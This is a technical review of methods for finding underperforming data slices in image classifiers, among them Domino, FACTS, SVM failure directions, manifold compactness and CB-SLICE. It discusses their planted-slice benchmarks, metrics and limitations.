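### Planting weaknesses in 1,235 classifiers

A few convincing slices do not reveal how many others a method has missed. To measure this, Eyuboglu and colleagues manipulated datasets so that classifiers trained on them would do badly on a group that the researchers already knew. They then ran each method without access to the group labels and compared its slices with the planted one. They planted three types of slice:

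- A *rare slice* is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the data, so the classifier sees few examples of it.
- A *correlation slice* contains the examples that go against a correlation between the label and another attribute. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.
- A *noisy-label slice* is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

The team kept a trained classifier only if its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings, each made up of a dataset, a classifier and one or more known slices.

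| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEGs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Photographs make up 80% of the settings and correlation slices 57%, so an overall score says little about, for example, rare slices in X-rays.

In one example, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected 30,000 CelebA portraits in which eyeglasses and neckties had a correlation of 0.8, and trained a classifier to detect neckties. It correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of those in this group who wore glasses. (The walkthrough gives 51.9%, but the code shown for that figure counts mistakes instead of correct answers, so the accuracy would be 48.1%.) Domino returned a slice of 69 portraits. The ten top-ranked portraits all showed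 people with glasses and no necktie, so the slice's precision-at-10 was 100%.

A trained classifier can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If Domino finds one of these instead of the planted one, the benchmark counts it as a miss, although the result might be useful. The team therefore added 1,603 settings with *synthetic models*, which are random predictions with chosen error rates rather than neural networks. For photographs, these predictions were right about 40% of the time in the planted slice and 75% of the time elsewhere, with errors otherwise spread at random. This makes a miss easier to interpret, but the errors are less realistic.

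### What precision-at-10 leaves out

For each planted slice, the benchmark calculates the precision-at-10 of every discovered slice and counts only the highest. This raises the score of any method that returns several slices. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the data, ten randomly chosen examples will score 0.1 on average, but the best of five such sets will average about 0.22.

Precision-at-10 also leaves out every example ranked below tenth. Konforti and colleagues still used it in 2026, but they also calculated the share of the whole matched slice that belonged to the true group. They ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, an image dataset where the background is correlated with the type of bird. Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the examples in the matched slices came from the true groups. On CelebA the two figures were much closer, at 0.61 and 49%.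 A user might recognise the problem from the top of the Waterbirds slices, but would mostly be using the wrong examples if they retrained the classifier on every example in them.

### The results of 2022

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices in the 1,235 trained classifiers, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. A slice counted as identified if it was matched with a precision above a threshold, which the paper does not give. Stanford AI Lab noted at the time that the best method still missed over 60% of the coherent slices.

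The mixture model did best on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, with a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639. This was a 105% improvement on the next-best method, GEORGE, which implies that GEORGE scored about 0.31. All the methods compared used the same cross-modal embeddings, so the gain came from the way Domino sorts examples.

On correlation slices, however, a baseline that returned the cells of the confusion matrix did better than the mixture model. The necktie example suggests why. A classifier that has learned to look for glasses will raise false alarms mostly for people with glasses and no necktie, so the false-alarm cell is close to the planted slice. The cell leaves out people in the slice whom the classifier got right, but this does not lower the baseline's precision-at-10. The baseline does not describe the group, so its user still has to notice the glasses. But it takes almost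 no effort and is a sensible first check before running anything more complicated.

The evidence for cross-modal embeddings is also mixed. The team compared CLIP with BiT, an embedding trained on images without text, using the same mixture model for both. With synthetic models, CLIP's mean precision-at-10 on photographs was 0.570, about 9 points higher than BiT's. With trained classifiers, which are closer to real use, the two did not differ. Both were nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own last layer, although that gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a correlated feature, such as glasses, has to represent that feature somewhere, so its own embedding is useful for finding these slices.

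On X-rays with synthetic models, the best cross-modal embedding scored 0.765 and BiT scored 0.695. On EEGs, a cross-modal embedding scored 0.697 and one without text scored 0.532. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary, cross-modal embeddings are better by at least 9 points, but the gap on X-rays was 7 points and there was a tie on photographs. A good image embedding may be enough to find slices in photographs. Naming them still requires text, but the two steps can use different embeddings, since CLIP can be used to describe a slice found by any method.

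The team measured the accuracy of the descriptions only on photographs. Domino ranked the exact name of the planted slice, or a listed synonym, first for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices. The paper's abstract gives the overall figure as 35%. The name or a synonym was among the top ten phrases for 55.4% of correlation slices, 48.7% of noisy-label slices and 57.4% of rare slices. These results are impressive for a list of thousands of phrases, and they are a reason to read several suggestions instead of relying on the first. For X-rays and EEGs, the paper gives only examples. Some of the top five phrases for the X-ray slices were wrong, but in all three EEG examples the phrases correctly mentioned the patients' young age.

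### Descriptions outside the benchmark

Domino's descriptions have done less well when other researchers have tried it on classifiers without planted slices. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) checked whether the descriptions predicted failure on new images. They ran Domino on two ImageNet classifiers for six categories, including bananas, brooms and lemons. For each description, they searched five billion web images and labelled the first 50 that fitted it.

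Many descriptions never reached this stage because they were nonsensical or did not refer to the right object. This was true of 61.6% of the descriptions that Domino made by filling templates (one was "a photo of setup by banana") and 33.3% of those from a variant that used an image-captioning model. The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 8.6% of the new pictures for the usable template descriptions and 7.3% of those for the captions, compared with 11.5% of the original ImageNet pictures.

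Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's groups are barely harder than average. The comparison with ImageNet is probably too severe, since ImageNet accepts only one object as correct even when a picture shows several. The classifier failed on 1.3% of pictures retrieved from the same web collection using only the category name, so Domino's descriptions did lead to harder pictures. But a failure rate below 10% is far lower than a developer would expect from a systematic weakness. For instance, the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is coherent, yet the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. Groups whose membership depends on past errors could produce this pattern, as in the zebra example.

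Domino's slices can also be too broad to isolate a specific weakness. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested whether a public classifier could recognise a person in each of the 202,599 CelebA portraits. It succeeded on 94.4%. The groups with the worst results, identified from the portraits' recorded attributes, involved hats. Domino's top slice contained 11,726 portraits. The classifier failed on 62% of them, and these failures made up 64% of all its errors. The slice overlapped little with the worst hat groups, and the researchers found Domino's descriptions too generic to help.

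*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* reports similar problems on three other datasets, where Domino missed most of the worst slices. The 2023 paper found that on FairFace, the face dataset used to test Spotlight, Domino returned slices of the most common ethnic group instead of the minority groups on which the classifier did worse.

A description can also be misleading. Konforti and colleagues applied Domino's naming step to a slice of women whom a classifier had labelled as men, and "man" was among the top keywords. The subtraction may explain this. If these women are less typical of their class in CLIP's embedding, subtracting the average woman leaves a direction that points towards men. The keyword would then reflect the confusion between the two classes without identifying which women the classifier gets wrong, or why.

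### What planted slices can show

Planting slices is the only practical way to count misses on a large scale, and it allows a fair comparison between methods. Stanford AI Lab released 984 of the classifiers with their slices so that others could test new methods on them. But a method that scores well on planted slices may not do as well on natural ones.

Planted slices come from already labelled attributes, so nearly all of them have a short, familiar name. Such slices suit an embedding trained on captions and a naming step that picks from common words. Real weaknesses may involve a certain kind of lighting, or a combination of features that has no ordinary name. Plumb and colleagues, who induced weaknesses with wrong labels in their tests, also leave open whether these differ from weaknesses that arise naturally.

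They add that the Domino benchmark plants a single weakness per classifier, which may make the results too optimistic. When they planted one, two or three weaknesses, every method they tested found a smaller share of them as the number grew. Many failures came from merging several weaknesses into one slice. Missing weaknesses also matters in practice, because a developer who repairs only one can make another worse.

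False discoveries are even harder to count. On computer-generated images, where Plumb and colleagues knew every weakness, about 7% of Domino's leading slices matched none of them. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for real photographs, because a slice that matches no planted weakness might still reflect a real weakness. *GH-ESD* points out that most benchmarks test whole-image classification and simple spurious correlations. They provide little evidence about models that must, for example, locate each pedestrian in a street scene.

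Eyuboglu and colleagues leave controlled user studies to future work. They warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security if it misses slices on which their models fail, and they recommend continuing to run standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test sets. They also note that embeddings trained on text and images from the web may reflect social biases, and ask whether this could make weaknesses on some underrepresented groups less likely to be found.

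## How does FACTS find the cases that break a misleading correlation?

Spotlight and Domino search for errors of the model under examination, whereas FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice) begins by training another model that is deliberately worse. Yenamandra and colleagues designed FACTS to find bias-conflicting slices, such as their example of chickens in the air. A model that looks only at the background will mistake these chickens for airplanes, which sets them apart from the other chickens.

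The same mistake can make Spotlight fail, because no ball can isolate chickens that lie among the airplanes. FACTS avoids this problem by looking at one class at a time, because chickens in the air are easy to separate from other chickens.

### Three datasets with a misleading correlation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets don't have this correlation, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

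CelebA is the collection of celebrity portraits that was also used to test Domino. The task here is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading attribute is gender. About 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, so a model can do well by never labelling a man as blond. Blond men are the only bias-conflicting group and make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

NICO++ is harder because it has many more conflicting groups. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) describe the original collection in *NICO++*. It contains about 232,400 real photographs of 80 kinds of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects in various settings, and two annotators had to approve each one. Yenamandra and colleagues sorted part of it into six broad classes and selected images so that each class usually appeared in one setting:

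| Class | Usual setting |
|---|---|
| Mammals | Rock |
| Birds | Grass |
| Plants | Dim lighting |
| Aircraft | Outdoor |
| Boats and ships | Water |
| Land vehicles | Autumn |

This gives six bias-aligned groups and 30 bias-conflicting ones, such as birds on water. The team made three versions, in which about 75%, 90% or 95% of the training images in a setting belong to its usual class. In the 90% version, for example, the training set has 2,552 images of mammals on rock but 50 images on rock from each of the other classes. The smallest groups, such as mammals in dim lighting, have 12 training images each.

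### Training a more biased model

An ordinary network does a poor job of separating aligned examples from conflicting ones, because it is large enough to both learn the background and memorise the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained such a network on Waterbirds, it correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but only 60% of such images in the test set.

They then strengthened the *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the network's weights, from 0.0001 to 1. The network still classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. A heavy penalty limits how much a network can fit. The background is easy to learn and gives the right answer for most images, whereas fitting the 56 exceptions hardly changes the average loss.

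For Sagawa and colleagues, who wanted better accuracy on rare groups, this was a drawback of ordinary training. FACTS uses it on purpose. The method trains a network $h_W$ with weights $W$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h_W(x), y)\right] + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. During training, the network sees each class equally often, since it might otherwise learn to predict only the largest class.

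Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. If it is too small, the network memorises the exceptions, and if it is too large, the network learns very little. A developer with group labels could pick the value that produces the largest gap between aligned and conflicting examples, but FACTS has to work without these labels.

Yenamandra and colleagues use the network's confidence instead. They train one network for each of several values of $\lambda$ and keep the version of each from the point in training where its accuracy on the training data peaks. For every example, they record the probability $p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ that this network gives to the correct label. They then calculate the variance of these probabilities within each class and average it over the $C$ classes:

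$$\sigma(\lambda) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \operatorname{Var}_{(x,y) \in D_c}\left[p_\lambda(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of examples in class $c$. The chosen $\lambda$ is the one with the highest $\sigma(\lambda)$.

Suppose the data contain 90 chickens on the ground and 10 in the air, and every chicken in the same setting gets the same probability.

| Weight decay | Probability of "chicken" on the ground | Probability of "chicken" in the air | Variance |
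|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.0576 |
| Too strong | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0009 |

The variance is highest when the network is confidently right about one group and confidently wrong about the other. If a share $q$ of the class is in the air and the two groups' probabilities are $a$ and $b$, the variance is $q(1-q)(a-b)^2$. It therefore grows with the gap between the groups, although it can be computed without knowing each example's setting.

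On the 95% version of NICO++, the variance was 0.023 at $\lambda = 1$ and no more than 0.011 at the other five values, which ranged from 0.0001 to 2. The network trained with $\lambda = 1$ also picked out the conflicting images best. But a high variance doesn't prove that the network relies on a spurious correlation. Mislabelled or blurred images could also get low probabilities, and the rule wouldn't separate them from conflicting images such as chickens in the air.

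The amplification worked on this dataset. With it, accuracy on the training images was 23 percentage points lower for conflicting groups than for aligned ones, compared with 0.1 points lower for an ordinary network. Ordinary networks did worse on conflicting groups in the validation set, increasingly so as the correlation became stronger, so their small gap in training reflects memorisation.

Sorting each class's images by the probability of the correct label, lowest first, now gives a list of suspected exceptions. Yenamandra and colleagues scored these lists by *average precision*, which is 1 if all the conflicting images come first and roughly equals their share of the class if the order is random.

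| How the team ranked the images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 |
| By an ordinary network's confidence | 0.14 |
| By the amplified network's confidence | 0.31 |

Some mitigation methods, including those from *Learning from Failure* and the later BAM, also train a biased model, but use it to decide which examples to weight more heavily in retraining. Their ways of amplifying bias scored 0.13 and 0.22 in the same test. Even a score of 0.31 is far from a clean separation, so a developer who treated the top of the list as a slice would include many ordinary images.

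### Sorting the exceptions into groups

A ranked list also mixes different kinds of exceptions. Airplanes on the ground and airplanes on water both come near the top, but a developer would want to know about them separately. FACTS therefore fits a mixture model to the validation images of each class, with 36 candidate slices per class. For one class, it maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, N_j(z_i)\, M_j(b_i)^{\alpha}.$$

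The slice's share $\pi_j$, the CLIP embedding $z_i$ and the normal distribution $N_j$ are the same as in Domino. FACTS adds $b_i$, the raw scores that the amplified network gives to all the classes before it converts them into probabilities, and $M_j$, a normal distribution over these scores. The embeddings group images that look similar, and the scores group images that the biased network treats alike. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the weight of the scores, and was 0.25 for the 95% version of NICO++.

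Domino uses the predicted label, whereas FACTS uses the raw scores. When the network mistakes a chicken for an airplane, the predicted label records only that "airplane" scored highest. The raw scores also show by how much, and which class came second. They can even set apart a chicken in the air that the network classified correctly, if its score for "airplane" was unusually high.

After fitting the mixture, FACTS assigns each image to its most likely slice and sorts the slices by accuracy, lowest first. For the bird class in the 95% version of NICO++, the first slice showed birds on water and had an accuracy of 21%. The next two showed birds at sunset (22%) and birds with trees (33%). The sixth showed birds on grass, the usual setting, and had an accuracy of 100%, so a user could easily discard it. Each slice was named after the most frequent keyword in its captions, which came from an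 image-captioning model.

The output can be repetitive because 36 slices is more than most classes need. In the blond class of CelebA, three of the six lowest-accuracy slices contained blond men. The non-blond class has no conflicting group, but FACTS still found coherent slices in it with reduced accuracy.

### How well it works

Yenamandra and colleagues measured precision-at-10 for the known conflicting groups on the test sets.

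| Dataset | Conflicting groups | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 30 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 30 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) later ran Domino and FACTS on NICO++ for *ViG-Bias* and got similar results. Domino scored 0.24 on all three versions, and FACTS scored 0.55 to 0.61. The more recent *GH-ESD* scored slightly higher than FACTS, at 0.64 to 0.69.

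The tie on Waterbirds is not very informative. Half of the waterbirds in the test set are on land, so ten waterbirds chosen at random would score 0.5 on average, and a method with several slices per class has several chances to score higher.

Chance also affects scores on NICO++. The test set has 50 images for each combination of class and setting, so a conflicting group makes up a sixth of its class. If a method drew 36 random sets of ten images from a class, the best match for a given group would score about 0.44 on average. FACTS beats this chance level on all three versions, but by much less than it beats Domino. Domino can score below the chance level because it doesn't keep the classes apart, and because a clustering may sort images by something other than their setting. For example, if every slice of mammals held a different species, each could contain a similar mix of settings.

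The team also tested which parts of FACTS matter, using the 95% version of NICO++.

| Information used by the mixture model | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels only | 0.26 |
| CLIP embeddings and an ordinary network's raw scores | 0.36 |
| CLIP embeddings only | 0.38 |
| CLIP embeddings and predicted labels | 0.38 |
| Amplified network's raw scores only | 0.58 |
| CLIP embeddings and the amplified network's raw scores | 0.62 |

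Only the two versions that use the amplified network's raw scores exceeded the chance level of 0.44. Replacing that network with an ordinary one lowered performance by 0.26, strong evidence that the amplification helps discovery. CLIP improved performance by only 0.04, though its embeddings also let a user match slices with text.

The raw scores may work so well here partly because of how the team built the dataset. Each class has its own usual setting, so a network that relies on settings gives a high "boats and ships" score to any picture with water and a high "plants" score to any dark picture. Its six scores then work almost like labels for the six settings. Real datasets rarely match classes to settings this closely. If some chickens were indoors and no class usually appeared indoors, the scores might not distinguish them from other chickens, and FACTS would have to depend more on CLIP.

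Precision also falls further down the ranking. Each conflicting group has 50 test images, and on the 95% version only 34% of a group's images were among the top 50 of its best-matching slice, compared with 15% for Domino. A person may be able to recognise birds on water from the first ten images, but the whole slice would be a poor source of group labels.

### The dataset and the deployed model

FACTS examines a different model from the one a developer plans to use. Yenamandra and colleagues define a bias-conflicting slice only by its label and attribute, regardless of the deployed model's accuracy. A slice that FACTS returns is therefore evidence of a correlation in the dataset that the deployed model may or may not rely on.

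The amplified network misclassified some conflicting images that an ordinary network classified correctly. The team's heatmaps of these images highlight the parts that most influenced each prediction. They show that the ordinary network responded to the object, while the amplified one responded to the setting and predicted the class that usually appears there.

A developer should therefore measure the deployed model's accuracy on each slice before calling that slice error-prone, especially since Yenamandra and colleagues rank slices by "model accuracy" without specifying which of the two models they mean. Even if the deployed model does well on chickens in the air, the slice still shows that such pictures are scarce in the data, which would be useful to know before training the next model.

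An amplified model can also expose small groups that the ordinary model has memorised. Yenamandra and colleagues argue that a search for errors may miss a group that a large network has memorised without learning to classify new examples of it. For example, the ordinary network made no mistakes on the 56 waterbirds on land in training but misclassified 40% of such birds in the test set.

Held-out data would normally reveal this weakness, but it also contains few examples from rare groups. In the 90% version of NICO++, the validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, so it contains only about three mammals in dim lighting. Since the amplified network also fails on training images, a developer can look for rare groups in the larger training set.

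Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) object in *LADDER* that such heavy weight decay departs from standard training and ties FACTS to its own training procedure. The objection is serious for anyone auditing a finished model, because FACTS needs the training data and several training runs. A hospital that had bought an X-ray classifier could run Domino on it, but probably not FACTS. The objection matters less to a team that has its own training data and wants to know which correlations a model could learn from it. Ghosh and colleagues also find that slices from both FACTS and Domino often lack coherence.

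Yenamandra and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by gradually lowering the weight decay within a single training run. This method ranked the conflicting images slightly better on Waterbirds and CelebA, but worse on the two NICO++ versions they tested.

FACTS also has a narrower aim than Spotlight or Domino, because it looks only for slices caused by a correlation. The paper leaves mislabelled and ambiguous examples to future work. FACTS assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. A photograph of a bird on grass at dusk would violate this assumption, because in NICO++ grass is correlated with birds and dim light with plants. An amplified network might rely on whichever attribute is easier to learn, which would hide the other.

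The original experiments all used ResNet50, a common image-classification network, so it is unclear how well FACTS works with other networks. Strong weight decay may affect them differently. Sagawa and colleagues found that it greatly changed how ResNet50 treated rare groups but brought no improvement for BERT, a language model. *GH-ESD* adapted FACTS to object detection, where a model must locate each object in a picture. It counted an image as an error if the model got any object in it wrong. This version had a precision-at-10 of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for *GH-ESD*'s own method, which examines each object separately.

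## What else can define a slice besides closeness in an embedding?

Spotlight, Domino and FACTS all look for examples that lie around a common centre, either in an embedding or in a biased network's scores. But the examples a model fails on may not share a centre. For instance, old women with and without hats may form two separate clusters, even if a classifier fails on both for the same reason. Other methods define a slice by a direction, by chains of neighbours, by named concepts, or by a sentence about a single object.

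### A direction towards the errors

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a second, simple classifier to predict where the first one fails. For each class, it fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the CLIP embeddings of held-out images. The SVM finds the flat boundary that best separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is the *failure direction*, and an image's position along it indicates how hard the image should be for the first classifier.

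Their main example is a classifier that distinguishes old faces from young ones. They trained it on CelebA portraits chosen so that most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely errors. Domino and a ranking by the classifier's own confidence both selected these groups less consistently.

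An SVM this simple cannot memorise individual errors, so it has to rely on features many of them share. It therefore also flags similar images the classifier got right. On chest X-rays without an effusion (fluid around the lung), the classifier was wrong 12.6% of the time, but the SVM flagged 28.1% of the images, so the classifier had read at least half of the flagged images correctly. About 60% of the flagged X-rays were anterior-posterior images, compared with 38% of all X-rays in the class. The usual alternative to an anterior-posterior image requires a patient well enough to stand. The published percentages imply that the classifier's error rate was 18% on anterior-posterior images and 9% on the others, so the SVM had found a real difference in error rate.

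Jain and colleagues name a failure direction by subtracting the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a more specific one and checking how well the difference aligns with that direction. These captions describe how the errors differ from the correct answers, whereas Domino's phrases describe how a slice differs from its class. In a test on CIFAR-100, they made one narrow class rare within each of the 20 broad classes. The rare class's caption ranked first for 80% of the broad classes and in the top two for 95%. With only five candidates each time, guessing would have achieved 20% and 40%.

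The SVM's accuracy on new images also shows how consistent the errors are, and it rose with the strength of the correlation the team had planted. But low accuracy does not rule out a pattern. If a classifier fails on very dark and very bright photographs, no single flat boundary separates those errors from the correct answers in the middle of the brightness scale.

More generally, the method finds only the most prominent weakness in each class, as its developers acknowledge. This matters little on Waterbirds and CelebA, where no class has more than one bias-conflicting group. *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 for failure directions of 0.90 on Waterbirds and 0.70 on CelebA. On NICO++, where each class has five such groups, the score was 0.19, compared with about 0.17 for ten random images from the right class.

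*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) extracts several directions per class with partial least squares. This technique looks for a direction $w$ in the embeddings $x$ and a direction $h$ in a supervision signal $z$ that maximise the covariance

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w^{T}x)(h^{T}z)\right], \quad \lVert w \rVert = \lVert h \rVert = 1.$$

It then accounts for what this pair explains and searches again, so a second weakness can get its own direction.

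### Chains of neighbours

Yu and colleagues keep the embedding but measure closeness differently. High-dimensional data often lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, called a *manifold*. On a horseshoe, for example, the two tips are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. To approximate the surface, the team links each example to its ten nearest neighbours. The *manifold compactness* of a slice $S$ is then

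$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice.

The team compared compactness with variance, which measures spread around a centre. A narrower group should be more coherent, but the variance of blond men in CelebA (39.6) was higher than that of all blond people (36.2). Compactness increased each time the team narrowed a group.

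However, the measure counts links between neighbours, not distance along the surface, so two tight but unrelated clusters can together score as high as a single cluster. It also tends to give larger slices higher scores (the whole dataset would score 10), so comparisons need slices of equal size.

To find a slice, the method gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

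Here $\ell_i$ is the loss, $n$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ limits the size of the slice, and $\lambda$ sets how much coherence counts. With $\lambda = 1$, an isolated image with a loss of 3 adds 3 to the total. An image with a loss of 1 adds 9 if it has links in both directions with four images already in the slice. Isolated labelling errors therefore tend to drop out of the slice.

On 886 of the planted settings released with Domino, this method had the highest precision-at-10 for every type of slice.

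| Type of slice | Spotlight | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 32.3% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare | 28.7% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Noisy label | 43.2% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

It also produced the most compact slices, but this is weaker evidence because it maximises compactness directly.

Making a slice more coherent can also make it less error-prone. In a test on blond people in CelebA, raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 3 increased compactness from 3.7 to 8.0, but it also raised the classifier's accuracy on the slice from 18% to 45%. At the team's chosen value of 2, accuracy was 34%, compared with 76% for all blond people, and the sample images they show are all of men.

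The method needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for tasks other than classification. On driving photographs, it found a slice in which a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The photographs sampled from that slice were all taken at night. The search is slower than Domino's (171 seconds instead of 26 for 16,811 portraits), and a person still has to interpret the slice.

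### Concepts inside the model

Konforti and colleagues want the explanation to come from the model that made the error. Their method, CB-SLICE, requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "black bill", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A developer can therefore change one concept by hand (an *intervention*) and see how this affects the label.

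CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation examples and first looks for the concepts that most influence their labels. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, its score is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat y).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

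Suppose a model labels a landbird as a waterbird with probability 0.9, and gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8. Setting the concept to present changes nothing, but setting it to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.3. The divergence is then 1.03 and the score is 0.2 × 1.03 = 0.21. If the model had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the score would be 0.01. The filter can therefore miss a concept that the model confidently gets wrong.

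The method averages these scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then fits a mixture model to the scores that the network gives these concepts. Two extra terms in the training objective favour slices whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To name a slice, CB-SLICE intervenes again and measures how much each concept affects an example's membership of the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords.

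These keywords can separate errors where the model gets a concept wrong from errors where it gets the concepts right but the final answer wrong. In one Waterbirds slice, the model wrongly judged landbirds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background alone doesn't fully explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In another experiment, a model that added two handwritten digits read both digits of "1 + 1" correctly but gave the wrong sum when neither was red. Because 90% of its training examples of this pair were red, its second stage had seen too few examples without red.

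The team compared CB-SLICE with several other methods, including GEORGE and HiBug2, which searches for combinations of up to three attributes where accuracy is low. The table shows precision-at-10 on bottleneck models whose two stages were trained one after the other. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs in settings correlated with the animal, and MNIST-Sum is the digit task.

| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
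|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The difference was often larger for whole slices. Between 66% and 90% of the examples in CB-SLICE's matched slices came from the true groups, compared with 17% to 51% for Domino.

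The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. First, CB-SLICE sorts only errors, while the other methods sort all the images. On Waterbirds, the two known groups make up about 5% of the validation images but, judging by the reported accuracies, about 44% of the errors. Ten random errors would score about 0.22 on average, compared with about 0.03 for ten random images. Second, CB-SLICE returned more slices, which gives it more chances of a good match. On CelebA it returned 16 and Domino returned 2, because the CB-SLICE paper chose Domino's number using a general measure of how well clusters separate. The original Domino paper used 25.

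The slices contain only incorrect predictions, so a developer who wants an error rate has to collect every example with the same concepts from the full dataset.

The greatest limitation of CB-SLICE is that it needs a special architecture, the bottleneck model. The Waterbirds model needed labels for 112 bird attributes and four backgrounds. The concept lists also included the attributes behind the known slices, such as the background and the colour red, so the experiments don't show how well CB-SLICE works when nobody has thought of the relevant concept. The bottleneck models were also less accurate than ordinary networks on most of the known slices. An ordinary network classified 75% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 48% and 64% for the two bottleneck models. A developer who trains a bottleneck model just to find slices may therefore be studying weaknesses that are less severe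 in the original model.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by extracting concepts from an ordinary network that has already been trained. The researchers cut images into patches and break down the network's internal activations into a small set of recurring patterns. For each misclassified image, they calculate how the activations should change to make the prediction more accurate. A pattern is suspicious for a class if this correction tends to add it to images of that class that the network missed and remove it from images the network wrongly assigned to that class. On Waterbirds, the patches for highly suspicious patterns were mostly background.

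On CelebA, the suspicious patterns matched the gender label only weakly and seemed to show hair shape and length instead. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across the face, so no single type of patch captures it. Their method needs access to the network's internals and enough errors to analyse, but no concept labels.

### Concepts in the dataset alone

About 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Finding this imbalance doesn't require a classifier. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, look for such imbalances with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained it on CLIP's representations of image patches, so each feature has a strength and a rough location in the image. A language model names the features for readers, but the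 method does not use these names.

ConceptScope then separates concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. It covers the part of the image that shows the concept, and separately keeps only that part. Each time, it measures how well the result matches the class name in CLIP. The alignment score is the average of two ratios:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{match of whole image}}{\text{match without concept}} + \frac{\text{match of concept alone}}{\text{match of whole image}}\right).$$

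Suppose a picture of a turtle has a match of 0.30. If the match is 0.20 without the shell and 0.24 with the shell alone, the shell scores 1.15. If the match is 0.29 without the beach and 0.12 with the beach alone, the beach scores 0.72. Concepts that score well above the class average count as *target* concepts, and the rest count as *context* concepts. A context concept counts as a *bias* concept if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

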